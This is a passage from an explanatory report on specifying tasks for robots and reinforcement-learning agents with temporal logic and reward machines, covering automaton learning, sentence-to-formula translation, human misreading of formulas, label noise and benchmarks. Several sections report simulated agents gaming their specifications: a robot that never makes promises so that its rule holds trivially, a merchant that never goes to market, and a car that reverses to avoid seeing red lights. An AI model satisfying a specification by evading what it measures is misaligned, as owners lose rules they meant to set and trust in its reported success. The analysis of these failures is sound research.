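Stopping early is risky. When the learner considered only the three rivals closest in behaviour to its hypothesis and stopped if they gave it no question to ask, it succeeded in 64 of 100 runs with unrestricted histories and 40 of 80 in the environments. Across all the early-stopping runs in the environments, 135 ended with a wrong formula, and testing each on 300 random histories exposed only 21 of them. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most about 0.2% of random histories, so an owner could watch a robot using one for a long time before noticing anything wrong.

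### Learning an automaton from comparisons

People can rank hot tea, cold tea and no tea by comparing them, but not by only accepting or rejecting each one. They also generally find comparing histories easier than putting a number on each.

L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is the classical algorithm for learning an automaton from questions. It collects verdicts on whole histories and records them in a table, with a row for each beginning and a column for each possible continuation. For the order wish, part of the table looks like this.

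| Beginning | Then nothing more | Then a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | rejected | accepted |
| Bowl | rejected | rejected |
| Plate | accepted | accepted |

L\* treats two beginnings as the same memory state if their rows match. The rows for a bare table and for one where the bowl came first match in the first column but differ in the second. The three different rows correspond to *waiting*, *failed* and *done*. L\* keeps adding rows and columns until every further step leads to a row it already has. It then shows the resulting automaton to the teacher, who either approves it or points out a history that the automaton gets wrong. L\* adds any such history to the table and continues.

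*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L\* to a teacher who only compares histories. Its algorithm, REMAP, starts with an unknown value in every cell. When the teacher considers two histories equally good, REMAP gives them the same symbol. In the table above, every "rejected" becomes x and every "accepted" becomes y, with x < y. The rows become (x, y), (x, x) and (y, y), which still differ, so comparisons alone are enough to find the memory states.

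However, comparisons can't show whether y is worth 1 or 100. REMAP is given the list of possible values in advance, and whenever the teacher points out a history that the proposed machine gets wrong, the teacher must also give that history's true value.

If the teacher is consistent, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. With n memory states and v possible values, it proposes at most n + v − 1 machines, or four for the order wish. A teacher who can't check a whole machine can test it on random histories instead. To be 95% confident that the final machine is wrong on at most 5% of such histories, the teacher needs to accept the first proposal only if it passes 74 tests, and to require about 14 more tests for each later proposal than for the one before.

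The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle for a human teacher. REMAP sorts all the histories in its table, which must include each beginning followed by every possible label. The household robot's six propositions give 64 possible labels. For a machine with three memory states and two values, Hsiung and colleagues' upper limit is 2,925 histories if the teacher's counterexamples have at most three steps. In their tests on 14 grid-world tasks, where a program answered every question, sorting N histories took about 0.21 · N · ln N comparisons. That would be about 4,900 here. A designer could reduce this worst case by leaving out labels that never occur, but few owners would answer even a tenth as many questions.

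REMAP also assumes that the teacher can rank any two histories and never contradicts an earlier answer. Even a consistent teacher's answers may partly reflect how the questions are asked, as in Frederick and Loewenstein's experiments, so the machine could encode a preference that the comparisons created.

### When the comparisons are already fixed

REMAP chooses its questions, but sometimes a learner has only a record of past comparisons. Rahmani and Fu studied this problem for preference automata, whose ranks may be incomparable. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some preference automaton with at most k memory states fits a given set of comparisons. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest fitting automaton for every set.

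The proof starts from an older problem, already known to be NP-hard, of finding the smallest ordinary automaton that accepts one given set of histories and rejects another. Ranking every accepted history above every rejected one, and treating histories within each group as equally good, turns this into a problem about comparisons. An efficient method for comparisons would therefore solve the older problem efficiently too.

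The result concerns arbitrary sets of comparisons. If the set is informative enough, Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is guaranteed to recover the true automaton efficiently. It starts with a separate memory state for every beginning in the data and merges states as long as no comparison forbids it. An informative set, which they call a characteristic sample, meets these conditions:

- Its histories use every transition of the true automaton and end in every memory state.
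- For any two memory states that the algorithm might wrongly merge, some shared continuation leads to two histories of different rank.
- Every tie and every strict preference among its histories appears in the data or follows from other comparisons.

They tested the algorithm on the robot bee, using the true automaton to generate the comparisons. With 50 histories, the algorithm recovered the automaton in one of ten attempts. With 200 histories, each compared with half of the others, it succeeded in nine of ten. The larger test requires at least 10,000 comparisons, whereas the supervisor can write the same preference down in four lines.

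The algorithm also treats two ranks as incomparable if nothing in the data links them. It therefore can't distinguish an owner who was never asked about two outcomes from one who thought about them and couldn't decide.

People made the comparisons in *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (2025). The method uses a limited number of pairwise preferences to build a weighted finite automaton, which has numbers attached to its transitions. The automaton tracks an agent's progress through the task and guides its training. In a case study in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds, agents learned tasks with several ordered steps that they failed to learn without the automaton. This suggests that people's answers can be good enough to train on, although one case study in a grid world is weak evidence that the method would work for more complicated preferences.

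*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with a finished automaton and using it in place of the human judge. A program scores each history by the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, minus a small penalty for its distance from the next one. Suppose each subgoal adds 10 points and each square of distance subtracts 1. An agent that has fetched the coffee and is three squares from the office scores 7, and one that is still one square away from the coffee machine scores −1. The program uses the scores only to rank histories, and the agent learns a reward from the rankings.

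The method saves the designer from choosing a reward for every transition, and its agents often did better than those trained with reward machines. But no person answers any questions, so the method can't reveal a mistake in the automaton. The ranking also depends on distance, which isn't part of the automaton.

### From a sentence to a formula

A person can easily say "whatever you promise, you deliver", but to turn it into G(promise → F deliver), software has to recognize the structure "whenever A, eventually B" and then match A and B to the right propositions. Researchers call the second step grounding. If the software picks *enter* for B, the formula has the right structure, but a robot can satisfy it by walking into the study empty-handed.

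Many earlier tests scored only the structure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores both. It covers a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights, each with a fixed list of actions and objects. Every sentence comes with its correct formula, one history that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. A program produced the sentences by filling in 43 templates, so some are odd. In one, the software has to match "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" to *search(wine_glass)*.

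*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, also called GinSign, with earlier ones on this benchmark. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of formulas with the right structure, and the second is the percentage with both the right structure and the right propositions.

| Domain | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.7 / 60.1 | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 98.3 |
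| Search and rescue | 95.0 / 54.4 | 100 / 59.0 | 100 / 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 99.0 / 46.2 | 100 / 38.8 | 100 / 95.0 |

NL2TL has no grounding step, so the researchers added one that prompts a general-purpose language model. A formula is right only if every proposition in it is grounded correctly, so software that grounds each proposition correctly 80% of the time gets only about half of the formulas with three propositions right.

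GinSign makes a correct choice more likely by splitting it into two steps. It first picks an action, such as *deliver*, from a short list, and then considers only objects and places of the type that the action needs. A small language model takes the options as part of its input, so a designer can give it a new list without retraining it, although it is less reliable on unfamiliar lists. When English and colleagues left a whole domain out of training, the model chose the right object or place in that domain 94–97% of the time, but its F1 score was only 61–73%, which suggests that it did much worse on some items than on others.

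The general-purpose models in these tests ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Their low scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, especially when the difficulty is vocabulary, as with the wine glass. But even a better model can't infer from a sentence whether *deliver* becomes true when the robot hands over the tea or when it leaves the tea outside the door. That depends on the labelling function, so somebody has to supply that information.

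*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes each proposition in words for more than 200,000 requirements from 13 domains, including aerospace and medical devices. Its system first rewrites a requirement in stilted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", and a fixed procedure converts that into LTL. A checker then looks for formulas that no history can satisfy or that every history satisfies, and the system tries to repair them. Training also rewards the language model for formulas that pass the check.

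In the end, 86% of the formulas passed the check, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. At least 58% therefore passed with a different meaning from the reference, which the checker can't detect. For example, G(deliver → F promise) and G(promise → F deliver) both pass, although the first formula requires the robot to make a promise after every delivery.

A mismatch can occur without a software error, because a sentence can have more than one reasonable reading. "Knock before you go in" could mean once or every time, and a benchmark with a single reference formula counts one of those readings as wrong.

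### Combining words with other evidence

An unreliable translation can still be useful if the owner's verdicts on histories override it. Roy and Huang's learning method can include questions such as whether something required is missing. In their motivating example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. A hint that a delivery must follow every pickup cut the number of histories the teacher had to judge from 20 to 16.

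The effect of a wrong hint depends on how the learner uses it. When hints only changed the order in which the learner considered its candidates, it found the right formula every time, even with wrong hints. When it used hints to discard candidates, wrong ones cut its success rate to between 54% and 74%. Correct hints, however, saved more questions when the learner used them to discard candidates, up to 16% on average. As in the rest of the study, a program supplied the hints, already translated into logic.

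*RM-VLM*, the November 2026 method that gets its labels from a vision-language model, also builds the reward machine from descriptions and images. The images could help with grounding by showing what "on the table" looks like in a particular kitchen, though they can't show whether the owner minds a plate that hangs over the edge.

In another method, from KR 2026 (a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning), a user states a preference in LTLf and sees how it would change the agent's policy. Suppose the owner adds ¬bowl U plate when every plate is in the dishwasher. A robot that used to put out the bowls would now leave the table bare. On seeing this, the owner may realize that they wanted the plate first only if there was a clean one. The missing condition is easy to overlook in the formula, and the owner will notice it in the example only if the example happens to include a kitchen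 without clean plates.

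## How do specifications go wrong, and what happens then?

An agent can satisfy its specification every time and still not do what its owner wants. The owner may have misread the formula, the formula may leave something out, or the labels may be wrong.

### Can people read a formula?

Researchers often give readability as a reason for using temporal logic, but few have tested it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claim people can interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

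One study asked 62 adults, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods, to judge 30 specifications each. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, participants could answer that every plan satisfying it would win the game, that some of these plans could lose, or that no plan could satisfy it.

On average, they got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

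Participants judged most valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed a loss, they more often called it valid than invalid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan. This is a poor way to check a specification, because the owner needs to know the worst thing a robot could do while complying with it.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The game was new to everyone, though, and an operator who has worked with one robot for years might do better.

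Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began when two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL in a talk and make a mistake that nobody else seemed to notice. They identified likely misconceptions from 90 students' answers, then tested for these in three more groups. The table shows how often people made mistakes when translating in each direction.

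| Group | From LTL to English | From English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. The most common writing error, found in 64 of 398 answers, was misusing "always" (G), usually by leaving it out. Without its G, the household robot's commitment formula becomes promise → F deliver, which applies only to promises made at step 0. In the history where the robot promised tea at step 1, this formula is true whether or not the robot delivers the tea.

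About half of the 57 students also confused "until" with "weak until". Someone who reads the "until" in the ordering preference ¬bowl U plate as "weak until" would think a robot may leave the table bare.

Others added an operator that didn't belong. A common example was the extra G in G red U ¬red, written for a light that stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true if the light is off at the start. The same mistake at the study door gives G ¬enter U knock. Unless the robot knocks at the first step, this formula forbids it from ever going in, even after a knock.

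The students' software called the "next" operator "after", which some of them misunderstood. Renaming it "next_state" seems to have helped, since there were fewer such mistakes afterwards. Siu and colleagues suggest two bigger changes but didn't test either. One is to ask people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is. The other is to show example histories beside the formula. Learning methods that ask the owner to judge histories already avoid part of the problem, because the owner never has to read the formula.

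### True for the wrong reason

A robot that never promises anything satisfies G(promise → F deliver), because *promise* is false at every step and the conditional is therefore true. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where a formula is true but some part of it doesn't affect whether it is true.

An agent that maximizes its satisfaction probability has a good reason to make no promises. Suppose the kitchen is sometimes locked, so the robot has an independent 95% chance of keeping each promise. If it makes ten promises, it has only a 60% chance of keeping them all, whereas making none gives it a satisfaction probability of 1. Most owners would rather have a robot that makes promises and keeps 95% of them.

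A program can detect vacuity by replacing part of the formula with whichever truth value makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing *deliver* with "false" turns the commitment formula into G ¬promise. If a history also satisfies this stricter formula, the delivery clause made no difference. The silent robot's history satisfies it, so the program flags that history. The history with a promise at step 1 and a delivery at step 5 violates G ¬promise, so the delivery clause mattered there.

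The check flags histories that somebody should look at, but a flag doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the robot's battery dies in the kitchen, ¬enter W knock is vacuously true, and the owner has no complaint about the study door. For a trained agent, it is often enough to count the test runs in which *promise* is true. If there are none in 1,000 runs, a satisfaction rate of 100% is no evidence that the robot keeps its promises.

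Adding F promise doesn't fully fix the gap, because it only requires the robot to promise once, and the robot can choose the moment when the kitchen is most likely to be open. A better fix is to use a trigger that the robot doesn't control, as in G(ask → F deliver), where *ask* is true when somebody asks for tea. But if *ask* depends on the robot's own microphone, the robot can satisfy even this formula by staying out of earshot.

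Simulated agents do exploit such gaps. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's merchant, for example, obeyed its rule about bandits by never going to market.

Learned specifications can have gaps that never show up in training. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, in a building where the only way to the office goes past the coffee machine. The robot has always been to the coffee machine by the time it reaches the office, so a learner biased toward small reward machines will leave out the coffee step. In a building with a second entrance, the same reward machine would reward the robot for arriving without coffee.

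### One false event

Even a correct formula gives wrong verdicts if its labels are wrong. A false label changes a Markovian reward for only one step, but it can put an automaton in the wrong state and so affect later rewards too.

Suppose the robot's microphone registers a dropped spoon as a knock. The automaton for ¬enter W knock then moves from *waiting* to *done*, which it never leaves, so the robot can walk in unannounced from then on without a penalty. If a sensor falsely reports an entry while the automaton is still in *waiting*, the automaton moves to *failed*, and good behaviour afterwards makes no difference.

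If a sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Half the time, the first false alarm comes within 69 steps. A Markovian reward using the same sensor would be wrong at about two of the 200 steps.

Some automata are less fragile. The one for the commitment wish moves back and forth between *clear* and *owing*, so a false *promise* only makes the robot deliver an unneeded cup of tea. A false *deliver* is worse because it cancels a real debt, but the next promise makes the memory state correct again.

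Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much label errors matter in two small simulated environments. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. In SymbolWorld, the first room displays a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, that indicates what the agent must fetch and from where. The agents trained with correct labels and a correct reward machine, and succeeded every time. Then, at each step, a program had a fixed probability of removing one event from the label or swapping it for a random one.

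| Chance of tampering per step | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

These results are much better than one might expect from the 87% figure. A successful run in CookieWorld takes about 36 steps, so at the 1% level around 30% of such runs would contain at least one false label, yet fewer than 2% of runs failed. This is probably because, in any given memory state, most events have no effect.

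A few errors are very damaging, though. In every SymbolWorld failure, the agent fetched the wrong thing. If a false label arrives when the agent first sees the symbol, the reward machine moves to the memory state for a different errand, and the agent carries out that errand perfectly. Random noise rarely hits that moment, but a saboteur could aim for it. Nodari and Cerutti had military missions in mind, where sabotage is a realistic worry.

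### Remembering how sure to be

As one remedy, the agent can keep a probability for each memory state instead of assuming it knows which one is right. This helps even with good sensors, because most of the events that matter are rare.

Parac and colleagues describe a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the agent visited every square once, the sensor would on average go off 1.98 times because of coffee and 1.06 times by mistake. So when it goes off, there is only a 65% chance of coffee. For an event that happens at one step in 200, a detection by an equally accurate sensor would be correct only 33% of the time.

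The simplest response is a threshold, which treats an event as real if its probability is above, say, 50%. An agent can instead update its belief in each memory state by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of old memory state and label that lead there. After the coffee sensor goes off once, the agent assigns a probability of 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee yet".

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, found that both methods can fail badly. They trained a simulated miner to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The miner couldn't tell whether it had found gold, and had only an estimated probability that each square contained any. With belief updating, it usually dug in the same square repeatedly. Each dig raised its belief that it had gold, even though either every dig in a square produces gold or none does.

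An agent can become overconfident by treating repeated readings as independent evidence. In Parac and colleagues' example, an agent stays at the coffee square and gets the same reading two more times. Its belief rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done. Each had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot couldn't see which were done until it entered the kitchen. If it waits outside for t steps, belief updating gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the dishes are done, which is 98% after ten steps, even though the true probability is still one in three.

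Thresholds create a different incentive, which is to avoid seeing violations. In a third test, a simulated car had to cross an intersection without running a red light, and it could see only what was in front of it. If the light is green more often than red, a threshold treats every unseen light as green. The car therefore has a reason to reverse through the intersection, because it can't see the light while reversing and never registers a violation.

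Li and colleagues' solution is to train a neural network with memory to predict the reward machine's memory state directly from everything the agent has observed. In the kitchen and at the intersection, this worked about as well as giving the agent the true memory state. Thresholds failed completely at the intersection, and belief updating failed completely in the kitchen. But the network needs correct labels during training, as Parac and colleagues point out. The method therefore suits a robot that trains in a well-equipped laboratory and then works with cheaper sensors, but not one that never has reliable labels.

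Adalat and Belardinelli's graded scoring reduces the harm from small errors but not large ones. For ¬bowl U plate, a false reading of 0.1 for *bowl* before the plate arrives caps the final score at 0.9, and a false reading of 1 caps it at 0, however well the robot lays the table afterwards. Because the score depends on the worst moment so far, a single bad reading can do as much harm as it would with an ordinary automaton.

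### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

Noise causes more trouble when the agent also has to learn the reward machine, because a learner that treats every label as correct will try to fit the sensor errors too.

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, allows some of the data to be wrong. It samples ten possible versions of each recorded history, including each event with its estimated probability. A logic program then looks for the reward machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for each sampled history it gets wrong. Versions that come up often carry larger penalties, so the learner can treat the rare ones as sensor errors. The agent trains on the resulting machine and learns a new one if too many runs end in ways the machine didn't predict.

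The main tests covered three office errands and three tasks in which the agent had to touch moving balls of different colours. Only the sensors for the first events in each task were noisy, and their reports were right 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, except on the hardest errand at 80%, where one set of maps lowered the results. A learner that treated its labels as certain did well on the office errands without noise but much worse with it.

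Longer tasks are harder. When all readings were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall with four places and collapsed with five. If each of five events has an 80% chance of being labelled correctly, all five are correct only about a third of the time, so the learner sees few correctly labelled successes.

Surprisingly, when all the sensors for the coffee errand were noisy, agents did better with the learned machine than with the correct handwritten one. At every step, there is a small chance that the coffee and office sensors both go off by mistake. With the handwritten machine, these chances add up until the agent believes it has finished, and the run ends early. With the learned machine, this belief grows more slowly. So the most accurate statement of a task isn't always the best one to train on, though the owner should still use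 it to judge the results.

The method has limits that matter outside a simulation:

- It assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor could provide this, but then the method copes with noise about the steps, not about the outcome.
- The agent earns its reward for becoming more confident that it has finished, so repeated readings could in principle pay off here too. Parac and colleagues report that inflated beliefs had little effect in their tests.
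- A learner that may dismiss data can also switch back and forth between two wrong machines forever. This is mostly a theoretical problem, because each switch takes more new data than the last. In their example, the hundredth takes about 500 million new histories.

The results have improved with each version. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) stored the agent's values in tables, which ruled out continuous environments such as the one with the moving balls. When all the sensors for the coffee errand were noisy, that version became unreliable if fewer than about 75% of their reports were right, and at 50% it hadn't finished after 24 hours. It also had to relearn its machine more often as noise increased. The 2026 version avoids this by collecting more histories before each attempt.

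### When the rewards are noisy

Sometimes the labels are right but the rewards vary. An owner might rate the same tea service 7 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. No ordinary reward machine can fit both ratings, because it always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) therefore lets each transition give a random reward from a fixed range. Its learning algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within ε of the observed rewards. With ε = 1, a single transition with an average reward of 7.5 explains both of the owner's ratings. The algorithm only has to get the averages right, because machines with the same average rewards have the same best policies.

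They tested the method on two tasks: a miner sells ore at changing prices, and a farmer has to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. It learned the best policy in both. A learner for ordinary reward machines ran out of time on both tasks because it kept building larger machines to explain the random variation. A third method repeated each surprising history many times and averaged the rewards. It was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same history rarely occurs twice.

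The designer has to know ε in advance, which is reasonable for a sensor with a published error range but less so for a person. If the owner occasionally gives a 2 by accident, the learner will treat it as a real difference and look for something in the history to explain it. The range of one noisy reward also must not completely contain the range of another. If one transition gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2, the learner can't reliably tell them apart, even though their averages differ.

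### Are numeric rewards any safer?

People also make mistakes when they write ordinary numeric rewards, so a fair comparison has to consider which mistakes are easier to find and which do more harm.

Suppose the robot is at the study door with the tea. Delivering the tea gives a reward of 10, entering without knocking gives a penalty of 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward still needs one bit of memory to record the knock. If the robot walks straight in, it gets the penalty now and delivers the tea at the next step, for a total of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. If it knocks first, it avoids the penalty but delivers the tea one step later, for a total of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so it knocks. Any penalty above 0.9 would make it knock, so a designer who writes 2 or 50 instead of 5 gets the same behaviour.

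But if the robot has to put the tray down somewhere before it can knock, knocking delays the tea by ten steps instead of one. Knocking is then worth about 3.1, so the robot walks in unannounced. The designer could not have predicted this from the number 5 alone. A robot rewarded only for delivering the tea without entering unannounced would knock in both cases, because walking straight in is worth 0.

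| Mistake | Effect | How easy it is to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty much larger than intended | Often none | Hard, but often harmless |
| Penalty too small for some situation | The agent breaks the rule in that situation | Hard until the situation arises |
| Plus sign instead of minus | The agent breaks the rule on purpose | Easy in the first test |
| Contradictory formula | No policy can satisfy it | Easy, because a program can find it before training |
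| "Always" left out | The rule lapses after the first step | Hard, because the agent's results look better |

The last row is the most worrying, since leaving out "always" (G) was the most common mistake in Greenman and colleagues' study. A formula without its G is easier to satisfy than the one the owner meant, so the omission can't lower the satisfaction rate, and an owner who looks only at that rate will think the training went well.

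Formulas are easier to test than numeric rewards. A program can check whether a formula contradicts itself, whether it is true of every history and whether an agent satisfies it vacuously. The owner can also choose between two formulas without knowing which environment the robot will work in, by answering questions like Roy and Huang's about a history that one formula accepts and the other rejects. With a numeric reward, the owner can compare the totals for two histories, but a reward that ranks those two correctly may still fail when the distances change.

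The automatic checks can't detect a formula that is sensible but means the wrong thing, like many of the translations in Quansah and Bonnah's study. Reward machines can contain both kinds of mistake, because someone has to choose both the transitions and the rewards.

Formulas are probably easier to debug with software, while small mistakes in numeric rewards are more often harmless. None of the experiments here measured this directly. A direct test would have two groups of people express the same wishes, one with formulas and the other with numeric rewards, and count how often the resulting agents misbehave. The closest evidence is Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' lava example, where the learned reward failed after they removed one charging tile, but it used a single map and no person wrote the reward. Siu and colleagues' participants never saw a numeric reward, so nobody knows whether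 they would have scored above or below 45% with one.

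## How well do agents and robots follow these specifications in tests?

An agent trained on a single LTL formula has to train again for each new one. Much recent work therefore tries to produce one agent that can follow any LTL formula without further training.

### What the tests ask for

Researchers often test such agents in four simulated environments:

- **LetterWorld** is a grid of 7 × 7 squares with 12 letters, each of which appears on two squares. The agent moves one square at a time.
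- **ZoneEnv** is a flat area 6.6 metres across with eight circular zones in four colours. The agent steers a small robot that can sense how far away the zones of each colour are.
- **FrankaZoneEnv** has a simulated Franka arm, a common laboratory robot with seven joints. The arm has to move its gripper into coloured spheres in mid-air, and there is nothing to grasp or knock over.
- **Warehouse** has a robot that picks up and drops vases and crates. It moves between two marked regions and a door.

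The letters and colours are the atomic propositions. One LetterWorld formula, ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), requires the agent to reach b without touching a first, then d without touching c, then f without touching e. It nests three copies of the household robot's ordering preference.

An agent succeeds if its history satisfies the formula. Researchers write or sample the formulas, and the simulator supplies perfect labels. A success rate of 95% therefore means that the agent satisfied the formula in 95% of trials. It doesn't measure whether the formula reflects what people want, and some test formulas specify things people don't care about, such as which letter the agent touches first. The scores show roughly how often an agent would do what its owner wants if the owner wrote exactly the right formula and the sensors were perfect.

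### Six methods compared

Until recently, each team tested its method with its own code and formulas, so nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or an easier test. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplements six methods and four environments in one framework that runs on a graphics card. Ten training runs of one method, GenZ-LTL, now take 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours.

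They trained each method ten times in each environment it could handle and ran every trained agent 512 times on each formula. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on ten formulas per environment, all of which an agent can satisfy in finite time. A subgoal here is something to reach and the things to avoid on the way, such as "reach the plate, avoid the bowl".

| Method | What guides the agent | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Franka arm | Warehouse |
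|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The formula, rewritten after every step | 42 | 43 | 4 | 34 |
| GCRL-LTL | The next proposition to reach | 94 | 93 | 55 | – |
| DeepLTL | All the remaining subgoals | 87 | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| SemLTL | A description of the automaton's memory state | 79 | 83 | 51 | 83 |
| StructLTL | All the remaining subgoals, as short formulas | 90 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| GenZ-LTL | The next subgoal, with simplified sensor readings | 99 | 100 | 100 | – |
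| GenZ-LTL, full readings | The next subgoal | 93 | 96 | 45 | 84 |

The simplified readings make a big difference. If the subgoal is "reach the plate, avoid the bowl", the agent gets only its distances to the thing it has to reach and the nearest thing it has to avoid. "Reach the fork, avoid the spoon" produces the same kind of readings, so an agent that can do the first can already do the second. However, somebody has to program the simplification for each environment, and it works only if the sensor data can be split up by proposition, which isn't possible in Warehouse.

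StructLTL is the best method that doesn't need this help. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) introduced an early version to handle several propositions being true at once. DeepLTL treats every possible label as a separate symbol. The household robot has six propositions, so 16 of the 64 possible labels include *enter* but not *knock*, and DeepLTL's agent would have to learn that all 16 mean the same thing. StructLTL gives its agent the formula enter ∧ ¬knock instead. That may explain its lead in Warehouse, where the robot can carry a vase and a crate at once, but it can't explain the larger lead on the Franka arm, where the spheres never overlap and so at most one proposition is true at a time.

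Some of the differences may be due to chance. On the Franka arm, the 95% confidence intervals are ±27 percentage points for GCRL-LTL, ±17 for DeepLTL and ±22 for GenZ-LTL with full readings, so the table doesn't show which of these three is best.

Some formulas are also harder than the averages suggest. One in LetterWorld includes the clause G(h → (¬f U g)), which has the same form as the rule that promised tea must arrive before dinner. The formula also bans four letters and requires the agent to visit g, and to visit h and then i. GenZ-LTL with simplified readings satisfied it 97% of the time, GCRL-LTL 72%, DeepLTL 53% and LTL2Action almost never. The banned letters are probably the main difficulty, since DeepLTL's success rate also fell to 73% on a simpler formula that bans two.

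### Tasks that never end

Jackermeier and colleagues count how many times an agent completes the required cycle in a fixed time, because no finite test can show that it will keep visiting a place forever. On patrol-like tasks in LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL with simplified readings averaged 8.2 cycles, GCRL-LTL 8.0 and DeepLTL 5.3.

This score favours speed, as do rewards that count visits to accepting states, but a formula such as G F stove only requires that the checks never stop.

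The ranking changes when the agent has to reach a place and stay there. For these tasks in ZoneEnv, the score is roughly the number of steps the agent stays. StructLTL averaged 573, DeepLTL 540, SemLTL 533, GenZ-LTL 492 and GCRL-LTL only 30. In the top three methods, the agent learns when to make the guess the automaton requires, which is that it will stay from then on. GCRL-LTL trains its agents only to reach colours, which is probably why they don't stay.

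### Planning past the next subgoal

To test whether an agent considers later subgoals when choosing its first step, Jackermeier and colleagues built a small environment with two one-way conveyor belts. The agent has to choose a belt on its first step and can't go back. Both belts pass the same subgoals in the same order, except that one belt ends at a and the other at b.

GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time. When the agent chooses a belt, it is pursuing only the first subgoal, which is on both belts, so it always takes the same belt and is right half the time. GCRL-LTL plans a whole sequence of subgoals, but the part that chooses the agent's movements receives only the current one. The methods that use the whole task generally kept high success rates even when the subgoal that determined the correct belt was 32 steps down the list.

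They did much worse in a harder version, where the agent has to find the belts and then search a room for each subgoal, and gets no reward until it has reached them all. The agent learned the task perfectly in some training runs, but in others it always went to the same room or never earned a reward. These failures became more common as the list got longer. So a method that can plan ahead in principle may not learn to, because the agent so rarely succeeds by chance.

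In a less artificial test, a version of ZoneEnv, entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear, so the agent has to stay out of purple if it will need green later. StructLTL succeeded 93% of the time, DeepLTL 84%, GenZ-LTL 70%, and GCRL-LTL and SemLTL 67% each. SemLTL's agent has information about the whole task but apparently didn't learn to use it.

### What happens with more propositions

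The household robot has six propositions, but a robot in a real home might need dozens. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore trained agents on the Franka arm with increasing numbers of colours and tested them on the same formulas, which mention only the first eight. Every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with simplified readings. With 11 colours, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full readings had lost most of their success. StructLTL was the best of the general methods with up to nine colours, then declined sharply.

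This is because the agent has to learn which sensor readings belong to which colour, and every extra colour adds readings that are irrelevant most of the time. It is also because an agent guided by the whole task has to handle many more possible tasks. If colours can repeat, eight colours give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five places to visit, and eleven give 11⁵ = 161,051.

GenZ-LTL with full readings also fails, because taking one subgoal at a time solves only the second problem. The simplified readings solve the first problem by discarding every colour that doesn't matter for the current subgoal, but this also removes information the agent needs to plan ahead. For example, when it heads for a yellow zone with nothing to avoid, it gets no readings about purple or green zones, so it can't know that the shortest route would make the green ones disappear. None of the methods tested can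 both plan ahead and cope with many propositions without hand-programmed simplifications.

### Earlier claims about GenZ-LTL

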